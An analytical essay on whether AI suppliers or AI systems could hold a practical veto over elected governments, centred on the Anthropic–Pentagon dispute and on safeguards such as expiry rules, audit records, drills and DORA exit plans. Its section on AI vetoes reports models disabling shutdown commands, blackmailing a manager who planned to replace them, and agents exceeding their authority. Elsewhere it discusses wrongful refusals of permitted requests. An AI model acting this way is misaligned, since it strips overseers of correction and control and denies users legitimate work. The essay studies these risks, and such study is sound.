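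On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided by 20 November. The designation it had upheld remained in force, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Michael said that day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which left open whether it used Claude for anything else.

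### Who could refuse whom?

Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it could not stop the military from using the models it had already delivered. In the California case, the government did not dispute that the company could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor change or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model version for national security users after deployment.

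A supplier has far more power when it can intervene while its model is running. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect some harmful uses and intervene as they happen. In 2025 a commercial model declined some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A government that doesn't want a supplier to block its decisions should therefore care a great deal about which version it buys and who operates it.

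A supplier influences a model's behaviour through training, even if it has no access to the model after deployment. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions this way and that a "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage". Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's own testing of each model before use. Testing would probably reveal a model that always refused to help with a certain weapon, but could easily miss a rare refusal. If a model wrongly declines one request in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of detecting no wrongful refusals. Katsas's worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models. According to Lin, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any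 other "black box" model.

Michael also claimed that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Such a rule would matter a lot in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, though, the rule would have given the company an actual veto over urgent exceptions, at least when a commander kept to the contract.

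The government was able to drop Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's six-month timeline suggests that it found Claude harder to replace, but it had alternatives, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it at about the same time. Losing the $200 million contract was unlikely to ruin a company valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. The ban on dealing with contractors threatened to cost it more. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

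Hegseth's charge of a "veto" was mostly wrong, because Anthropic refused two uses of its own product and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. A refusal would come closer to a veto if every leading supplier refused the same uses, or if only one model were good enough for the job. The leading suppliers could conceivably all refuse, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and staff protests had already led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018.

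Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's need to know what its equipment will do would justify buying a different model. That need is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to drop Anthropic even in work unrelated to defence. Lin found that this part of the ban went furthest beyond the law.

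The appeals court's decision may have increased the government's power over suppliers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier that expects this may drop a restriction it considers important, so the decision favours elected leaders over companies. It is less clear that it favours the legislature, since the executive decides which companies to designate.

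### Values that arrive with the product

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that buying advanced AI can shift authority over values from elected officials to model developers. A developer's values come as part of the product, and influence which policy advice a model offers and how it frames a question. A government may not notice this influence, whereas it would know if another country threatened to cut it off from a payment network or a supply of chips. The researchers point out that this can happen when the model works exactly as its developer intended, so fixing faults in the model would not remove the influence.

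Suppose a small country's welfare ministry uses a foreign model to draft replies to 50,000 appeals a year. The developer has trained the model to be cautious about legal advice, so its drafts don't mention that applicants can go to court. Fewer people may sue as a result, though no minister chose to discourage lawsuits and nobody has threatened the ministry. The ministry could correct this by adding one sentence to the model's instructions, if someone noticed.

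The Anthropic dispute only partly supports the argument. The Pentagon knew which restrictions it disliked because they were in the contract, and it negotiated most of them away. A large customer with lawyers and technical staff is better placed to do this than the small country's ministry. We can learn little from the dispute about subtler influences on how a model summarises a report or ranks options, since neither side complained about those.

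Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that, whoever has the better case in such a dispute, the parties are making important decisions about values outside the established democratic process. This fits the Anthropic case, in which a company and a government department negotiated by email over whether AI could help to watch Americans on a large scale. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before such surveillance was practical, so the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause deferred to Congress less than it seems to. Where those laws left a gap, Anthropic's limit would have let the company decide, the Pentagon's clause would have let officials decide, and only new legislation could have given the decision to elected representatives.

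A supplier's position here also most resembles an army's claim to guard the nation. Amodei wrote that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Chile's generals claimed a similar duty to protect the political order, but they used it to limit an elected president on almost any issue. Anthropic, by contrast, applied its view to its own product, acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

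### When opacity suits the government

An elected government can benefit when nobody can follow how an AI system reached a decision. A minister who wants to cut benefits without a public argument might use a system that quietly rejects more claims instead of introducing a bill that parliament has to debate. A general might find it easier to blame a targeting system for a mistaken strike than to explain an order. In such cases the government keeps its power, while parliament, the courts and the public lose some of theirs.

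Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that an organisation can choose to be opaque, using trade secrets and contracts to shield itself from investigation. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks why a ministry's system rejected twice as many disability claims this year as last year. The ministry replies that its contract with the supplier forbids disclosure, and the supplier replies that only the ministry may release the records. Both answers may be true, but the ministry signed the contract and could have asked for different terms.

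Agencies, like ministers, can use a system as an excuse. A tax authority that dislikes a reform might tell its minister that the software cannot handle it before 2029. Such claims are sometimes true, as the Dutch delay over the savings tax suggests. A minister without technical advisers cannot easily tell a real limit from an excuse, so the practical veto may belong to the agency's managers and have little to do with AI.

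Officials can often avoid oversight just as well through ordinary secrecy as through AI. The law that Lin applied required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of the designation and explain it. Neither his letters nor the rest of the official record described any less intrusive measures he had considered. AI played no part in that omission, but it could make similar ones harder to detect, because a committee that obtains the full record of an AI-assisted decision may still be unable to understand it.

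One way to tell these cases apart is to see what happens when a minister orders a change. If the agency makes it within days, the system was never the obstacle, and earlier claims that "the computer" had decided were excuses. If the agency cannot carry out the order, the government has lost control too.

### What a veto by the AI systems themselves would take

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that policymakers treat states and companies as actors because of their position and effects, even though neither is human. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood. AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement.

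These examples show that AI systems have large effects, but not that they hold a veto. A bank whose model rejects too many loans can replace the model, which cannot sue to prevent it. To hold a veto of its own, rather than just be hard to switch off, an AI system would need at least three things.

To hold a veto itself, an AI system would need stable aims. A model that resists an instruction in one conversation and complies after a small change of wording has no consistent position for a government to confront. Its aims would also have to persist when a new model replaces it. When Anthropic replaces an old Claude model with a newly trained one, the new model might not share the old one's preferences.

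To hold the veto, an AI system would need some awareness of its leverage. A model that refuses without knowing that the government depends on it may cause an outage, but it cannot bargain by threatening one. Unless officials depend on a single system, other models would also have to refuse, because officials could otherwise move the work to one of them. Copies of one model might refuse alike without communicating, but different developers' models would probably need some way to coordinate.

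Tests in 2025 found partial examples of such behaviour. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that some models disabled a shutdown command so they could finish a set of problems, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. In a fictional company that Anthropic's researchers created, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a manager who planned to replace them. The researchers had given the models access to the manager's secrets, so the models had some idea of their leverage.

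The 2026 incidents were more serious because they happened outside invented scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported models that exceeded their authority, including the agent that got into the Australian health portal. The Bank of England took recent incidents as evidence that agents can be hard to control in groups as well as individually, so coordination is no longer just a theoretical possibility.

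All this is good evidence that instructions do not reliably limit what a capable agent does, but much weaker evidence that agents have political aims. In most of the reported cases, the agents seem to have gone too far in pursuing a task they were given. None is known to have resisted a government's decision for weeks or demanded a change of policy. The tests are also hard to interpret. Researchers designed many of them to tempt the models, and models can sometimes tell they are being tested, so a model might behave better or worse in a test than it would at work.

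An AI system could block a decision without aiming to. Suppose an elected government orders its agents to move a benefits system to a new supplier. The agents have no view on which supplier is better, but they keep restoring the old one because their task is to prevent interruptions. Officials would have to stop the agents before the move could go ahead. That would be a nuisance if it took an hour, but it could take much longer if the same agents also controlled access to the servers.

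### Is AI a normal technology?

The main reason to doubt that AI systems will take over areas of policy comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained under human control, and it distinguishes a model's capability from the power people give it. On this view, a tool cannot hold a veto, and saying that it does obscures the role of the people who chose to buy it, connect it and dismiss the staff who could have replaced it.

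They also expect adoption to be slow. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and the last can take decades. Factories needed that long to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to change their layout and working practices. Organisations have more reason to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption gives institutions time to introduce audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access and ways to stop it. More of people's work would consist of controlling AI.

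Much of the evidence from finance and electricity suggests that people still make the decisions. Very few British financial firms let AI agents act largely unsupervised, and grid operators still use AI mainly for advice. US civilian agencies also dropped Claude quickly, which suggests that most of the US government did not depend on it in early 2026.

Tools hold no vetoes in the ordinary sense, but a practical veto exists when officials cannot realistically carry out a decision. Conventional technology can create one without having any intentions. Old tax software, for example, helped to delay a Dutch reform by three years. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people made the choices behind dependence on such systems, but the minister who inherits it may not have made any of them.

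Their argument about speed is weakest for the armed forces, which they explicitly leave out of their analysis. Maven is already in wide use, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace a model it had first used about two years earlier. Even if average adoption is slow, a few offices can quickly come to depend on AI, and that is enough to create a reserved domain.

Institutions do adapt, but often only after a visible failure. Spain kept a risky voltage limit for years until the grid collapsed, and Dutch officials ignored warnings until the parents' cases became a scandal. This pattern is more reassuring for benefits and electricity than for intelligence, where a failure may never become visible. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions will notice a growing dependence before it becomes hard to reverse. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more strongly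 for most industries than for secret ones.

### Could AI strengthen politicians instead?

Another objection is that AI might give elected leaders control over areas that civil servants or generals have dominated for decades. Rozenshtein fears that a president could use it to control the whole executive branch. Ministers have always depended on officials who know more than they do. If a department sends a minister 100 memos a week and the minister has time for 20, the officials who choose those 20 have considerable power. An AI system could read all 100, compare them with last year's and point out where the department has changed its figures.

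Defence could benefit most from capable AI models. In his list of military prerogatives, Stepan rates the military's power as low where informed civilians help to design policy. New democracies often had few civilians who could question a budget for frigates. A minister with a capable model could at least ask why one navy pays twice as much as its neighbour for similar ships.

This is an advantage, but it depends on what data the model receives. If the navy supplies all of it, the model's summary may only be a clearer version of the navy's case. And a minister who stops reading the memos depends on whoever configures the summary instead of on civil servants.

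The stronger reply is that a president who can check every memo may control the bureaucracy better while escaping the legislature's oversight, because officials who might have objected, resigned or testified have less influence. The effect would be more democratic if legislators had similar tools. A committee with ten staff could use a model to search 100,000 pages of contracts for a clause that a ministry hoped would go unnoticed, but only if the ministry had to hand over the contracts.

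## What keeps the final say with elected officials?

A parliamentary committee can search a ministry's contracts only if a law obliges the ministry to hand them over. Most other protections for elected officials must also be in place before a dispute starts, and each addresses a particular way officials can lose the final say. Rules written in advance can help when a system acts too fast for officials to step in. Records and independent tests help officials who cannot judge the system's output, and trained staff and alternative suppliers help those who depend on it too much to switch it off.

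### Rules for a system that acts before anyone is awake

Suppose a legislature wants AI to protect power companies' control networks from intruders, and permits automatic action on five conditions.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Two separate detectors must report an intrusion | To reduce false alarms |
| The system may only cut a company's outside connections | To rule out counterattacks |
| It may cut off no more than three companies at once | To limit the damage from a mistake |
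| Connections return after 30 minutes unless an officer extends the cut | To make a person decide |
| The permission lapses after a year unless the legislature renews it | To force a review |

In Rozenshtein's hypothetical, a foreign military AI probes the US grid at 3.47 a.m. and an American system counterattacks on its own. Under these conditions, the American system would have been allowed only to cut the grid's outside connections. An officer would have had until 4.17 to decide whether to keep them cut, and the president could have considered retaliation later that morning.

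Suppose a storm brings down power lines, and engineers log in from home on unfamiliar laptops to reroute electricity. Both detectors report an intrusion, and the system locks the engineers out for half an hour. The legislature could add an exception for storms, but an attacker could then wait for a storm. An attack on four companies at once would also defeat the rule, because the cap would leave one of them unprotected.

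The limits on time and on the number of companies contain the damage even in situations the drafters did not foresee, where the detector condition does not work. If half an hour without outside connections costs a company at most 200,000 dollars, a mistake of any kind costs at most 600,000 dollars before an officer has to decide, provided the system cannot cut the connections again. Stock exchange circuit breakers are better-tested rules of this kind, and China's experience with them in 2016 shows that badly chosen limits can make a panic worse.

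Legislators could instead tell the system to act "proportionately" and let it decide what that means in a storm. It might handle the storm better, but it would be making the judgement the legislature wanted to make itself. Rozenshtein sees a similar difficulty with "law-following AI", meaning models with legal limits built in, because developers would first have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

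An expiry date on a power is most useful when its holder cannot renew it alone. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely do, and Rozenshtein counts more than 40 emergencies still in force. He suggests that Congress could make declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, but that would achieve little if the president could still renew them alone.

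Congress has a mixed record with expiry dates in its own laws. When it passed the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, after the attacks of September 2001, it set parts of the law to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of those parts permanent, and it then repeatedly extended the rest. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the extended provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date, in June 2015, helped critics end the practice, but they knew about it only because of the leak.

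A deadline also loses its force if nothing else can do the system's job, because legislators will renew the permission whatever they think of it. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress authorise highly capable AI systems before the executive deploys them, when refusing is much easier. But he notes that a president can veto limits on presidential power, and that a polarised Congress would struggle to override the veto.

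### Records, tests and second opinions

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need the data the system received, the exact version of the model, its settings and its output. They also need to know what the person who saw the output did next, and how long that took. With the right version and settings, they can rerun a case with one detail changed. Dutch investigators could have resubmitted a sample of childcare claims with only the applicants' nationality changed, and compared the risk scores. Such records are expensive to keep, and they hold personal data that someone could steal.

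The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes requiring an identifiable official to review any life-altering decision AI makes in US public administration and document the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Agencies would also have to publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions, including its criteria, its known limitations and the ways to appeal. The inventories look more useful than the approvals, because an approval step can prove little, while journalists and members of Congress could at least use the inventories to see where to look.

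For secret systems, which could not appear in a public inventory, Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts cleared to examine classified systems. He also wants Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions until 1995. He warns that agencies may capture their inspectors, and that legislators and judges who understand AI may still defer to the president.

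An agency could also buy a second AI system from another supplier and investigate whenever the two disagree. This would miss any mistake that both systems make, and separately built systems often make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

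AI models have more in common than those students' programs did. Developers train them on much of the same public text and images, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

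Suppose two systems each judge the same 1,000 benefit claims as valid or invalid, each gets 50 wrong, and they share 25 of those errors. They will disagree on 50 claims. Officials who check those 50 will find 25 of the first system's mistakes. The other 25 will look especially safe because both systems agree on them. If the errors were independent, officials would find 47 or 48 of the first system's mistakes.

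A check that uses different evidence is therefore more useful than one that only uses a different company's model. The agency could, for example, phone a random sample of claimants or compare their claims with employers' payroll records. Both take longer than running a second model, and the phone calls need staff.

### Practising without the system

Airlines have long experience keeping people able to take over from machines. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

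In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The study was small, but it suggests that grid operators should practise planning an evening's generation without the AI forecast, as well as switching equipment by hand.

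The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought back basic lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. An institution can evidently revive a skill while some people still have it. But only realistic drills could test whether a tired crew could navigate this way in a war.

Minimum staffing shortens the time a service needs to recover. In the earlier example, switching off the tax authority's refund system would cost 600 million dollars, because staff would need 30 days to take over. If the authority spent 8 million dollars a year to keep 100 reviewers who could take over fully within five days, a shutdown would cost 100 million dollars, less than the 150 million that the disputed rule wrongly froze each year. The supplier would also have more reason to change the rule when asked.

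Reviewers with nothing to do would soon lose their skills, so the authority should give them a random share of real claims. Comparing their decisions with the system's would also help to show how often it is wrong. A finance ministry will still be tempted to cut the posts, because it sees the cost every year and may never see the benefit. Writing the minimum number of reviewers into law would make that harder.

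Drills also disrupt services for the public, since payments slow down and tired staff make mistakes. An agency can avoid most of this disruption by practising only on quiet days, but it will then learn little about how it would cope when it is busy.

### Leaving a supplier

Many systems are too complex for staff to replace, so officials also need to be able to change suppliers. The European Union has made this a legal duty in finance through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act requires banks, insurers and investment firms to withstand and recover from technological disruption (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*).

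A firm must have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. According to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the strategy must account for the risk that the supplier fails. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching other regulations or giving its clients a worse service, and it must test its plans. Orbiq's commercial *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) has firms complete a separate plan for each contract and log every test.

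DORA also lets authorities supervise the suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Each has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the company releases software updates. A supplier that withholds information or resists an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of 365 billion dollars would pay at most 10 million dollars a day, or about 1.8 billion over six months.

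These powers have gaps. The daily penalties enforce requests for information, inspections and progress reports, but not recommendations. An inspection outside the EU needs the supplier's consent, and the host country can object. If a supplier opposes an inspection, national authorities may be able to make financial firms end their contracts with it. That could hurt the firms as much as the supplier, so the threat is credible only if the firms' exit plans would work. DORA is too new for anyone to know whether a large bank could leave its main cloud company in a crisis.

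A government could copy parts of this approach for its own AI systems, starting with a list of what it depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors chose the 19 companies partly by using registers of financial firms' technology contracts. With a similar register, a government could learn that 11 agencies relied on one model before it had a dispute with the supplier.

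The contract should also give the government a copy of the model that it can keep running if the supplier withdraws. The Pentagon was in a strong position against Anthropic partly because the company could not shut down models it had already delivered. Holding a copy means paying for computers and staff to run it, and the copy will fall behind newer models. Using two suppliers avoids relying on an outdated copy but costs more, and an outage could still stop both models if they run on the same company's cloud.

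### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. Two competent people must separately confirm any match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

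These duties mainly address opacity and do little for officials who depend on a system, because a grid controller can stop safely and still leave a city short of power. Article 14 does not require drills or spare staff. Awareness of automation bias may also help overseers less than the skill and independent evidence that mattered in the aircraft experiments.

The act covers less critical infrastructure than its broad categories suggest. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, under which an AI system is high-risk in this area only if it meets three conditions. Its developer must intend it as a safety component. It must help to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And a government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity, so the same software can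 be high-risk at one company but not another.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. They exclude demand forecasts, outage warnings and systems used only for cyber security. Forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand are also excluded, although the paper acknowledges that a faulty one can affect the grid's stability. Yet forecasting is one of the main ways grid operators use AI.

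That exclusion may not last. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026, after the consultation on the draft guidelines had closed. The amended act treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is meant only to improve efficiency. Someone could argue that a forecasting system whose failure could cause a blackout meets that description.

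The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, public benefits and the other listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private power company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to buy early and put off major improvements.

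Missile defence, military targeting and much intelligence work are outside the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says the act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. National security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, according to an article on Verfassungsblog. So a government might claim the exemption for a system that mostly does police work.

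### Would a faster rival win?

A government that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a rival that lets faster AI systems make them. If an officer needs 30 seconds to approve an interception and the missile will hit in ten, waiting for approval could mean losing a city. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to push states to replace people even where the states would prefer not to. Rozenshtein warns that presidents could use an arms race with China to argue that transparency and delays in Congress are too dangerous.

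The Stimson Center answers that winning such a race also means safeguarding accountable government. This is a good reason to care how a country wins, but it will not persuade a general who expects to lose. A more persuasive argument is that a fast system can also lose by making mistakes, as Knight Capital's trading software did.

Whether the speed of automatic fire justifies its extra mistakes depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. Suppose automatic fire stops 95 per cent of enemy missiles but hits a friendly aircraft once in every 10,000 flights, while a crew that checks each target stops 80 per cent and hits a friendly aircraft once in every 100,000. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. At those rates, automatic fire would have stopped about one more missile than the crew and shot down about four more friendly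 aircraft. With 1,000 missiles and the same number of flights, it would stop 150 more missiles and still shoot down about four more friendly aircraft, which most commanders would accept.

However, most of the measures described here take no time during an attack. Legislatures debate rules and expiry dates beforehand, investigators read the records afterwards, and crews hold drills in peacetime. Drills could also help win a war, since an enemy will try to jam, hack or bomb whatever the other side cannot fight without. The objection applies mainly to approval steps and tight limits on what a system may do. It hardly applies to public services, because rival countries gain nothing when an official takes a week to process a childcare claim.

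A legislature could set tight limits on AI in weapons during peacetime and let the president lift them for 30 days when an attack begins. This exception could become permanent, as many US emergencies have. Governments also cannot easily inspect each other's military software, so each may lift its limits because it suspects that the other already has. Requiring a vote in Congress to extend the 30 days would not remove that suspicion, but the president would have to defend it to legislators who could refuse the extension.
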